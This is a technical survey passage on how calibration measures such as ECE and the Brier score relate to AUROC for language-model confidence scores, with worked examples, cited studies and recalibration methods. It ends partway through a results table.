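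Among calibrated scores for the same answers, a higher AUROC means a wider spread, and the widest spread comes from using all the available information. Suppose the true probabilities for four equal groups of answers are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. Scores equal to these probabilities have an AUROC of 0.85. A coarser model might score the top two groups at 80% and the bottom two at 20%. Its scores would still be calibrated, but their AUROC would be 0.80.

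Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, proves the general result using the Gini index, which is a rescaled AUROC when outcomes are right or wrong. Among calibrated scores, only the true probabilities maximize the index. If uncalibrated scores are allowed, every strictly increasing distortion of the true probabilities also maximizes it, so someone who chooses a model by AUROC alone may pick one with badly wrong probabilities.

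### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score reflects both properties, and a formula known as Murphy's decomposition separates them. Let s be a score and r the share of answers with that score that are right. The average squared error among those answers is (s − r)² + r(1 − r). Averaging over all scores gives

Brier score = average of (s − r)² − average of (r − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

where μ is the base rate. The first term is the calibration error, measured here with squared gaps. The next is resolution, which is larger when success rates differ more between scores. The last is the uncertainty due to the base rate, and it is the same for every score given to the same answers.

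Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence, and 70% of those are right. It gives the other half 60% confidence, and 30% of those are right. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.2 and 0.3, so the calibration error is the average of 0.2² and 0.3², or 0.065. Both success rates are 0.2 from the base rate of 50%, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. The Brier score is 0.065 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.275. Here is how the Brier score compares with other scores for the same answers.

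| Scores for the better and worse halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.065 | 0.04 | 0.275 | 0.70 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The original scores have a worse Brier score than a constant prediction of 50%, even though they contain useful information. Recalibration replaces 90% with 70% and 60% with 30%, which removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. AUROC stays at 0.70 because recalibration doesn't change the order.

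The bottom row shows why resolution differs from ranking accuracy. Reversing the scores leaves resolution at 0.04 because the two groups still have different success rates. An unrestricted recalibration map could swap the scores back and recover all of that information, but the best an order-preserving map can do is give every answer 50%.

*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) extends this split to a broad family of losses that includes log loss. For each loss, the calibration term is the loss between the stated score and its calibrated version, and the resolution term is the loss between the calibrated version and a constant.

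They also show that AUROC-like measures and resolution can disagree about which of two calibrated scores is better. The 70% and 30% scores in the table have an AUROC of 0.70 and a Brier score of 0.21. Another calibrated model that scored a tenth of the answers 100%, a tenth 0% and the rest 50% would have a lower AUROC, 0.68, but a better Brier score, 0.20, because squaring the distances gives more weight to a few certain answers. Delong and Wüthrich prefer to choose a model by the terms of the decomposition, since the Gini index in effect weights errors differently for each model it compares. This makes sense when the scores will be used as probabilities, but less so when a reviewer will use only their order.

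### Using AUROC to check calibration

Applying the formula for calibrated scores to scores that may not be calibrated gives the AUROC those scores would have if their probabilities were correct. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) calls this the implied AUC. A difference between the implied and observed values is evidence of miscalibration.

*The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) gives a lending example that uses the Gini index instead of AUROC. The observed Gini index was 0.4395, but the model's own probabilities implied only 0.2823. The model ranked borrowers better than its probabilities implied because those probabilities were too close together.

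Miscalibrated scores can also have equal implied and observed AUROCs, so equality does not show that scores are calibrated. For example, the 90% and 60% scores in the table have an average of 75% and an average distance of 0.15, so their implied AUROC is 0.5 + 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 0.70. The observed AUROC is also 0.70, although both scores are far too high.

A stricter check compares whole ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of right answers above a cutoff against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cutoff, and AUROC is the area under the curve. In the example, 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones lie above a cutoff between the two groups. If the stated probabilities were correct, the figures would be 60% and 20%. The two curves therefore differ, although the areas under them happen to be equal.

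*Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2020) proves that scores are calibrated exactly when the ROC and mROC curves coincide and the average score equals the base rate. Both conditions are necessary. In a simulation that multiplied all the odds by the same factor, the curves stayed very close together, and only the average revealed the miscalibration.

Comparing the observed and implied AUROC can also explain why AUROC has fallen on new data. In one of their examples, a medical risk model starts with an AUROC of 0.740. If the new patients are more alike but the model's probabilities are still correct, both the observed and implied AUROC fall to 0.641. If the patients vary as much as before but the predictor is less informative, the model is miscalibrated, and the observed AUROC falls to 0.641 while the implied AUROC stays at 0.740.

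Ranking accuracy can help to find the right probabilities when new labels are missing. Tasche considers lenders who can estimate what share of borrowers will default but don't yet know which ones. Many recalibration maps match that share, so he chooses among them by assuming that AUROC has stayed the same. With two groups of equal size and a base rate of 50%, probabilities of 90% and 10% match the base rate, as do 60% and 40%, but only 70% and 30% also give an AUROC of 0.70. With more groups, several sets of probabilities can fit, so the method needs further assumptions about the shape of the map.

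### From accurate probabilities to a good ranking

The results above concern exact calibration or exact order. Transfer theorems deal with scores that are only approximately good. They use regret, which is how much worse a score does than the best possible score. The best possible score is each answer's true probability of being right, given all the information available for scoring it. Squared-error regret is the average squared distance between the stated and true probabilities. Ranking regret is the AUROC of the true probabilities minus the AUROC of the score.

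Agarwal (2018), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, shows that

ranking regret ≤ √(squared-error regret) ÷ (μ(1 − μ))

Two answers can be ranked in the wrong order only if their stated probabilities contain errors. If the true probabilities are 80% and 60%, the errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points to reverse or tie the stated ones. A reversed pair adds to ranking regret in proportion to the difference between its true probabilities, so small probability errors can cause only a small loss of AUROC.

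If a model is right 50% of the time and its probability estimates are typically off by 1 percentage point, squared-error regret is 0.0001 and ranking regret is at most 0.04. The bound is weaker when wrong answers are rare. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same 1-point error allows a ranking regret of up to 0.21, because small differences in probability can then decide the order of many pairs.

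Agarwal proves similar bounds for other losses. For log loss, the bound divides the square root of the regret by √2 × μ(1 − μ). Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that for a broad class of losses, no guarantee on the error of the probabilities can improve faster than the square root of the regret. Cutting the regret to a hundredth therefore cuts the guaranteed error to a tenth at best.

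These theorems require accurate probabilities for individual answers, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Squared-error regret is the sum of the calibration error and the resolution lost when a score fails to distinguish answers with different true probabilities. A score that always equals the base rate has no calibration error, but it loses all the resolution, and its AUROC is 0.5 even when another score could rank the answers well.

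### From a good ranking to accurate probabilities

No such theorem can hold in the opposite direction for raw scores, because an increasing map can distort the probabilities without affecting the ranking. Narasimhan and Agarwal (2013), in *On the Relationship Between Binary Classification, Bipartite Ranking, and Binary Class Probability Estimation*, prove a weaker result that first applies the increasing map with the lowest squared error. After that correction,

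squared-error regret ≤ √(8μ(1 − μ) × ranking regret)

They call this a weak transfer because finding the map requires labelled data or full knowledge of how scores and outcomes are related.

The proof begins with a user who accepts every answer ranked above some cutoff. Accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of c and rejecting a right one incurs a loss of 1 − c, so the ideal user accepts an answer when its true probability of being right exceeds c. A user who has only the ranking may accept some answers with probabilities below c and reject some with probabilities above c. Each of these accepted answers ranks above each of the rejected ones despite being less likely to be right, so every such pair is in the wrong order and adds to ranking regret.

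The number of these pairs is the number of wrongly accepted answers times the number of wrongly rejected ones. At a cutoff where the two kinds of mistake cost about the same, ranking regret therefore grows roughly with the square of the extra cost. The best cutoff costs no more than this one, and for every value of c it satisfies

extra cost ≤ √(2μ(1 − μ) × ranking regret)

For calibrated scores, the Brier score is twice the user's average cost when c is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Squared-error regret is therefore twice the average extra cost, so it is at most double the bound above, or √(8μ(1 − μ) × ranking regret).

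The best increasing map calibrates the scores without harming the ranking. Where the success rate falls as the score rises, the map merges the scores and assigns their combined success rate. In the earlier example of three confidence bands with success rates of 10%, 95% and 85%, the map merges the top two bands at 90%. This raises AUROC from 0.86 to 0.88 because pairs of answers from those two bands become ties, which count half, while in the reversed order they counted less than half on average. Isotonic regression is the standard way to estimate such a map from labelled answers.

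This map produces calibrated scores even when the original ranking is useless, because it can give every answer the base rate. Recalibration therefore doesn't require good ranking, but the quality of the ranking determines how informative the calibrated probabilities are about individual answers.

The guarantee is loose. With a base rate of 50% and a ranking regret of 0.01, squared-error regret is at most √0.02, or about 0.14, which allows a typical error of 38 percentage points. For comparison, always predicting 50% has a squared-error regret of at most 0.25. The theorem is more useful for showing that the corrected probabilities approach the true ones as ranking regret approaches zero.

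Narasimhan and Agarwal also give a bound for a map fitted on n labelled answers, which adds 96 × √(2 ln n ÷ n) and a smaller term for the chance of an unlucky sample. At 10,000 labels, the first term is about 4.1, although squared error cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only at about 230,000 labels. The constants are large because the proof covers every possible distribution, so the bound does not estimate how many labels a real recalibration needs.

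Their experiments were more encouraging. They trained a ranking model on a third of a data set of 4,601 emails, some of them spam, and then discarded that third. They used parts of another third either to fit an increasing map for the ranking model or to train a new probability model, and tested both on the rest. With little data, fitting the map gave lower squared error. With more data, the new model did better, because the map could not correct mistakes in the original ranking.

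A score has low ranking regret when its ranking is close to the best one possible with the available information, even if its AUROC is not high. If half the answers have a true probability of 70% and the other half 30%, the best possible AUROC is 0.70. A score that reaches it has no regret, and an increasing map can recover the exact probabilities from that score. If the available information determines whether each answer is right, the best possible AUROC is 1, and a score with an AUROC of 0.90 has a regret of 0.10.

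For factual questions, an ideal judge could usually tell from the full text of the question and answer whether the answer is correct. Ranking regret is then close to 1 − AUROC. If half the answers are correct, an AUROC of 0.90 gives a bound of about 0.45 on squared-error regret, which is worse than the regret of 0.25 from assigning every answer a probability of 50%. The bound falls below 0.25 only when AUROC exceeds about 0.97.

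## Comparisons across models and sources of confidence

Mathematically, a score can rank well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. To find out how often either happens in practice, researchers have mostly measured many models and compared the results.

The best-known early study is by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who introduced P(True). *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) repeated one of their findings, that models trained only to predict text are best calibrated when they are large and the prompt includes worked examples. Size also improves accuracy, so it is hard to tell what improved the calibration. The same problem affects most later comparisons.

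### Eighty models on one test

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of about 12,000 questions in subjects from physics to law. Each model gave a short explanation, an answer and a percentage for its confidence, with instructions to hedge its wording if it was unsure.

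That single response supplied three confidence scores. The first was the stated percentage, and the second was the average token probability over the whole response. For the third, a separate language model read the response with the percentage removed and judged how certain the wording sounded.

Tao and colleagues conclude that good calibration does not imply good ranking. They report that the correlation between ECE and AUROC across models is generally low, and close to zero for hedged wording.

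Their full list of results gives a more mixed picture. For hedged wording the correlation is indeed about zero, but for stated percentages it is about −0.9 and for token probabilities about −0.7. A low ECE is good and so is a high AUROC, so these negative correlations mean that the better-calibrated models also tend to rank better. (These are ordinary correlations, which usually come out larger than the Kendall correlations in the paper, but that would not turn −0.9 into something near zero.)

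There are still clear exceptions. These results are for stated percentages:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 88% | 0.025 | 0.778 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 92% | 0.075 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 0.286 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.526 |

Phi-4-reasoning is much better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, but its confidence percentages are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone choosing between them by ECE alone would pick Phi-4-reasoning, even though its percentages are of little use for deciding which answers to check.

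Hedged wording is an exception to the pattern. It gave Qwen3-0.6B an AUROC of 0.763, higher than the 0.705 of Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times larger. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions, and that the judge gave these responses low confidence. Many of them were also wrong, so the AUROC partly reflected failures to follow instructions rather than the model's own doubt.

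Another weakness is that the study dropped an average of 17% of responses, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, because it could not extract an answer or a confidence score. These omissions may explain a discrepancy in its main example of reliable confidence without high accuracy, Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode. The text gives the model's accuracy as 67%, but the full results list 88%. Reasoning models often ran out of space before answering, so the higher figure may cover only the questions Qwen3-235B finished.

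### How accuracy affects ECE

Much of the link between calibration and ranking in these results probably comes from accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so answering more questions correctly lowers its ECE even if its confidence doesn't change.

Switching on Qwen3-8B's optional reasoning mode raised accuracy from 58.7% to 84.0% and lowered the ECE of its stated percentages from 0.320 to 0.073. Accuracy rose by 25.3 points and ECE fell by 24.7, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 91% and the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy. AUROC also rose, from 0.712 to 0.764, which a constant average confidence cannot explain.

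A model that states about 90% confidence on every question will be far too confident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on very easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work out how large the effect of accuracy can be. Suppose two models give right answers the same spread of confidence as each other, and do the same for wrong answers, but one model is right more often. If both are overconfident at every level, then

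difference in ECE = difference in accuracy × (1 − average confidence when right + average confidence when wrong)

If two models both average 95% confidence on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, but one is 60% accurate and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.31 and 0.13. Their Brier scores also differ, but their AUROCs are equal because AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers.

The proposed remedy is ACE, for accuracy-controlled evaluation, which compares two models in three ways:

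- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution alignment keeps every answer but reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's.
- Candidate alignment collects the answers of both models and has each model judge all of them.

Yang and colleagues applied these controls to eight pairs of models or settings. Three pairs consisted of a small and a large model from the same family, and the other five consisted of the same model with more and with less reasoning. With five datasets and three sources of confidence (stated percentages, P(True) and agreement among samples), this made 120 comparisons.

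Before any control, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. Of the three controls, distribution alignment changed which model had the lower ECE in 51 of the 120 comparisons, instance alignment in 46 and candidate alignment in 43. The original order held under all three in only 28% of comparisons. Reversals were noticeably more common when the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

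The original ECEs may still be correct despite these reversals. Suppose one model gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while another gives every answer 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment reweights the stronger model's answers until only 60% are right, but its confidence stays at 80%, so its ECE rises to 0.20. It now looks worse calibrated than the weaker model, even though its confidence matched its accuracy before reweighting.

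So whether to control for accuracy depends on the question. A user who will act on a model's percentages needs them to match the model's actual accuracy, and raw ECE measures how closely they do. A researcher who wants to know whether reasoning makes a model better at recognizing its own mistakes has good reason to remove the effect of accuracy. AUROC suits that purpose, and the reweighting in distribution alignment would leave it unchanged, because it weights answers only by whether they are right.

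Unlike the other two controls, candidate alignment requires a model to judge answers it did not write, and a model may rate its own answer above a better one. This probably explains why the other two controls agreed with each other in 79% of comparisons, while candidate alignment often reversed the order when they did not.

### What a correlation across models cannot show

Larger and more accurate models may do better on both ranking and calibration for separate reasons, so even a correlation of −0.9 can't show that improving a model's ranking would improve its calibration. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change one of the two in a given model and measure the effect on the other.

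The 80 models are also not independent. Thirty-three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and some of those differ only in the numerical precision of their weights. If the Qwen developers did something unusual in training, its effect would be counted many times.

The size of the correlation depends on which models a study includes. Among models that were at least 70% accurate on MMLU-Pro, the correlation for stated percentages is only about −0.35, or about −0.65 without Phi-4-reasoning. The weakest models, which have both very high ECE and near-chance AUROC, account for much of the overall pattern. A developer choosing between two strong models could therefore infer less about ranking accuracy from calibration, or the reverse, than the full set suggests.

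A correlation also describes only relative positions. If every model's confidence rose by five percentage points, the models' ranking by ECE could stay the same while all their probabilities became less accurate.

### Does better ranking cost calibration?

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off between ranking accuracy and calibration, which is almost the opposite of what the correlations above suggest. The study built a benchmark called RMCB from 347,496 reasoning traces, the step-by-step texts that reasoning models write before answering. The traces came from six open models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters.

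The study left the models unchanged and trained separate estimators to predict whether each final answer was right. Each estimator used the model's internal activations, statistics of the token probabilities, or the text of the trace. The training questions came from ten datasets and the test questions from six others.

ETTIN, a small text encoder that takes the question and the trace as input, had the best AUROC (0.672). ETTIN-HGA, a version that also uses how the trace divides into steps, had the best ECE (0.148). No method was best on both measures, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe as a persistent trade-off.

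The results are weak evidence for a trade-off. ETTIN-HGA had an AUROC of 0.670, only 0.002 below the best, while results for each method varied by 0.03 to 0.04 across the six models. Among the ten methods in the main results, those with higher AUROC tended to have lower ECE, with a correlation of about −0.8. Without the two methods with the lowest AUROC, the correlation is still about −0.6. Because the ten methods had similar results, different methods would be expected to score best on the two measures even without a trade-off.

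The way the study chose its estimators also matters. Each method went through up to 100 rounds of tuning, which picked the version with the highest value of

0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE)

Under this formula, a version that gains 0.01 in AUROC scores better overall if its ECE rises by less than 0.015. The tuning could therefore reject the version that ranks best because its probabilities were on the wrong scale, although that fault is often easy to correct afterwards.

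Khanmohammadi and colleagues adopted the formula because optimizing AUROC alone in preliminary experiments often led to very poor calibration. This is unsurprising, since AUROC doesn't measure whether the scale is right. The result doesn't show that a good scale would have harmed the ranking.

Moving from the training datasets to the test datasets was another source of miscalibration. The share of right answers fell for every model:

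| Model | Right in training data | Right in test data |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 70% |
| Magistral-Small | 60% | 37% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 74% | 65% |
| QwQ-32B | 80% | 65% |

The average fall in accuracy is 14 percentage points. An estimator trained on data where 83% of Qwen3-8B's answers are right will tend to give probabilities that are too high when only 68% are right. The best ECE in the study is about 0.15, similar in size to this fall. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ECE weights the datasets equally and the table pools all the answers, but the fall is large enough to account for much of the error.

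Lowering the log-odds of every score on a dataset by the same amount could correct much of this. The scores would stay in the same order, so the AUROC on that dataset would not change. The correction would require an estimate of how often the model is right on the new questions, which a modest number of labelled answers could provide. To show a necessary trade-off between ranking and calibration, the study would have had to correct each method's scale and still find that the better rankers were worse calibrated.

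The results on MedMCQA, the medical test set, may also be unreliable. All six models were right on only 23% to 29% of its four-option questions, which is about as good as guessing. Four of them had been right on 67% to 83% of the questions in MedQA, the medical set in the training data, so the low scores look more like a fault in the answer key or the grading than a lack of medical knowledge. Such a fault could explain why nearly all the methods had flat calibration curves on MedMCQA, since any confidence score would look uninformative if answers were marked right or wrong at random.

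In RMCB, these estimators ranked answers modestly well and transferred poorly to new datasets. These results don't show that better ranking requires worse calibration.

### Different scores for the same answers

Comparing several confidence scores for the same answers holds accuracy constant. Tao and colleagues did this for the Qwen3 models by drawing ten more responses to each question and counting how many agreed with the original answer. Here are the results for the smallest and largest models in that comparison.

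| Source of confidence | 0.6B: ECE | 0.6B: AUROC | 32B: ECE | 32B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.228 | 0.689 |
| Token probabilities | 0.579 | 0.570 | 0.149 | 0.688 |
| Hedged wording | 0.356 | 0.763 | 0.218 | 0.705 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.334 | 0.628 | 0.082 | 0.817 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, stated percentages and token probabilities ranked the answers equally well, but token probabilities were much better calibrated. Agreement did best on both ranking and calibration. For the smallest model, agreement had the lowest ECE, but hedged wording had a much higher AUROC, partly because of the broken responses described earlier.

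Agreement had the lowest ECE for all seven sizes of Qwen3 in this comparison, but the highest AUROC for only four. So even with accuracy held fixed, the best-calibrated score was often not the best at ranking answers. Agreement also requires ten extra responses per question, which takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length.

RMCB allows a similar comparison for longer reasoning. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279. An estimator using token probabilities reached 0.639 and 0.178, one using the model's internal activations reached 0.653 and 0.165, and the text encoder ETTIN reached 0.672 and 0.160. The four methods rank in the same order on both measures, but the comparison favors the trained estimators, which had learned from labelled answers how often the model was right, while the stated confidence came straight from the model. Fitting a recalibration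 map to the stated confidence would have made the ECE comparison fairer. The AUROC comparison needs no such correction.

Token probabilities did much better in a multilingual study by Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 23 versions of open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities had the best calibration and ranking, agreement among ten samples came second overall, and stated percentages had the worst calibration.

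The two studies use "token probabilities" for different quantities. Terranova and colleagues took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D at the point where it answers, and rescaled them to add up to 1. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token in the response, including the explanation. An explanation contains many words that are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right, so averaging over them probably hides much of the model's uncertainty.

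Results from questions without answer options support this explanation. When the models wrote their own answers, Terranova and colleagues could not use the letter probabilities, so they averaged the token probabilities across the answer instead. This score had an ECE of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for hedged wording. The advantage of token probabilities on multiple-choice tests may therefore not carry over to ordinary questions.

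Asking a model about its confidence can also change the confidence being measured. When the prompt asked only for an answer, the ECE of the letter probabilities averaged 0.11. It rose to 0.28 when the prompt also asked the model to express its confidence in words, with five examples.

To measure the calibration of hedged wording, someone also has to decide what probability a phrase such as "I think it's B" conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked between seven and ten native speakers of each language to give the lowest and highest probability that each phrase suggested. The readers disagreed, and speakers of different languages gave different probabilities to phrases meant to express the same level of certainty. Japanese speakers, for instance, gave lower probabilities than others to phrases meant to sound highly certain. The calibration of hedged wording therefore depends on the reader as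 well as the model.

Some changes to a model moved ranking accuracy and calibration in opposite directions. Terranova and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions generally improved the ranking accuracy of token probabilities and sampled agreement but worsened their calibration. Tao and colleagues' full results show the same pattern for token probabilities, although their text reports improvements on both measures. Among the six Qwen3 sizes that could be compared, this kind of training raised ECE (worse calibration) at all six and AUROC (better ranking) at five.

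The order of the languages also differed between calibration and ranking. Averaged over models and sources of confidence, English had significantly lower ECE, and so better calibration, than every other language except French. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, was significantly higher than that of French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not significantly different from that of German or Hindi. Accuracy explains only part of the differences in calibration, because language was still associated with calibration after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

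## Experiments that correct the confidence of a fixed model

Researchers can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy by keeping its answers and replacing only their confidence scores. They fit a recalibration map, a function that turns each score into a probability, using answers already marked right or wrong. Then they test the map on other answers.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) computed confidence from token probabilities for five open models on seven tasks. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, but its average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26. The models therefore ranked their answers fairly well but gave the wrong probabilities. An increasing map can correct this kind of error, according to Narasimhan and Agarwal's theorem.

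### Temperature and Platt scaling

The simplest maps work on log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 to get probabilities from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. Applied to a confidence score, it is

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

where logistic regression on the labelled answers finds a and b. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* made standard in 2017, has no b and sets a to 1 ÷ T. Researchers usually choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers.

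A temperature of 2 lowers a stated 95% to 81%. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −2 lowers the same 95% to 37%. Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 50% to below it, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive number leaves them positive.

This limit matters for weak models that state high confidence on nearly every question. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every score is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, the ECE after temperature scaling is more than 0.5 minus the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B was right on 22.4% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling gave 0.060.

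Both methods need few labels (Shen used 200) because they fit only one or two numbers. Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so a researcher has to cap stated confidences first, for example at 99.9%, or answers marked 100% will stay at 100%. Beta calibration, a variant from 2017, fits separate weights for ln(p) and −ln(1 − p), so it can correct scores near 0 and near 1 by different amounts.

Temperature scaling doesn't change how a single score ranks answers, and neither does Platt scaling if its slope is positive. When the score is nearly useless, the fitted slope can be negative by chance, which reverses the ranking. This may explain a result in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), where Platt scaling lowered a Llama model's AUROC from 0.510 to 0.481. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.510 into 0.490, and a different set of test answers could account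 for the rest of the drop. The paper describes such losses as inherent to recalibrating overconfident models, but a map with a positive slope doesn't cause them.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan proposed two methods that correct confidence scores without assuming a formula for the correction: histogram binning in 2001 and isotonic regression in 2002. Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. Each share is estimated only from the labels in that bin, so 200 labels spread equally over ten bins leave 20 for each estimate. If the true success rate in a bin is 70%, an estimate from 20 labels is off by about 8 percentage points on average.

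Histogram binning can make calibration worse. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared four maps for correcting stated confidence percentages. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, histogram binning raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.232, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.021.

Histogram binning also changes the ranking in two ways. First, it gives all scores in a bin the same value, which discards any order they had. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered AUROC for this reason. Second, it can reorder the bins, which helps if the original order was wrong. In the earlier example of three confidence bands with success rates of 10%, 95% and 85%, histogram binning ranks the middle band highest and raises AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that a reordered score is in effect a different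 score.

Isotonic regression estimates the increasing map with the lowest squared error, so it can create ties but never reverses the order. The procedure starts with the outcomes (1 for right, 0 for wrong) sorted by score. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the procedure pools the two and gives both their average. It repeats this, pooling larger groups if necessary, until the values never fall. Here is the result for six answers:

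| Score | .90 | .92 | .94 | .96 | .98 | .99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | .5 | .5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the scores rise, the outcome drops from right to wrong only once, between .92 and .94, so the correction gives both answers the value .5. The four right answers and two wrong ones form eight right-wrong pairs. In the original scores, the right answer is higher in every pair except the one at .92 and .94, so AUROC is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The correction turns that pair into a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC rises to 7.5 ÷ 8, or 0.9375.

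*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that a map can't improve AUROC if it never reverses the order. The example shows that this holds only if the map creates no ties. A tie can also do harm on new answers, because it discards correct information if answers scored .94 are generally more reliable than answers scored .92.

Six labels are far too few for this map. It gives 100% to every score from .96 up because the three answers in that range were right, but three answers that each had a 70% chance of being right would all be right about a third of the time. It gives 0% to a score of .90 because of a single wrong answer. Its ECE on the six answers is 0 only because it reproduces their outcomes. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) used 15,000 labelled examples to fit isotonic regression for one multilingual test and 12,000 for another.

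### Questions with three or more options

On a multiple-choice question, a model has a logit for each option, a raw number that the softmax function turns into a probability. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by T first, so

probability of the top option = 1 ÷ (1 + sum over the other options of e^(−gap ÷ T))

where the gap is how far an option's logit lies below the top one. Many people believe that this leaves every ranking unchanged. The option with the highest logit does stay on top, so the model's answer to each question is the same. But with three or more options, the order of confidence across questions can change:

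| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, −20 | .982 | .881 |
| 5.2, 0, 0 | .989 | .871 |

The question with logits (4, 0, −20) has one serious alternative to the top option, with a logit 4 lower. The other question has two serious alternatives, each with a logit 5.2 lower than the top option's. Raising the temperature to 2 multiplies the single alternative's weight relative to the top option by 7.4, and that of each of the two alternatives by 13.5. The model's confidence therefore falls further on the question with two serious alternatives.

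*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows that changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence. In its example with three images and four options, one image has the second-highest confidence at a temperature of 1, the highest at 0.3 and the lowest at 3. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that reordering matters only for the vanishingly small subset of inputs whose confidences are equal at exactly the chosen temperature. This undercounts the swaps, because two inputs swap ranks if their confidences cross anywhere between 1 and the chosen temperature.

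When a question has only two options, such as "yes" and "no", the top probability at a given temperature depends only on the gap between their logits, so applying the same temperature to every question cannot change how the questions rank by confidence. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), raising the temperature on yes-or-no questions lowered the ECE of Gemma-31B and left AUROC almost unchanged.

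Vector scaling gives each option its own multiplier and offset, so it can correct a model that picks option A too often. Dirichlet calibration, which Meelis Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, also lets each option's new value depend on the log-probabilities of all the options. Both methods suit tasks with fixed labels, such as a set of diagnoses, better than ordinary multiple-choice tests, where option A means something different on every question.

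| Method | Numbers to fit (K = number of options) | Effect on the order of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | None for a single score or two options; possible swaps with three or more |
| Platt scaling | 2 | None if the slope is positive |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | Ties within bins; bins can swap |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Ties, but no reversals |
| Vector scaling | 2K | Can change both the order and the answers |
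| Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | Can change both the order and the answers |

### Tests of calibration and ranking together

Shen's study examines the stated confidence of eleven small open models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. These four results show the range of outcomes.

| Model and test | AUROC before | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic |
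|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.516 | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 0.468 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
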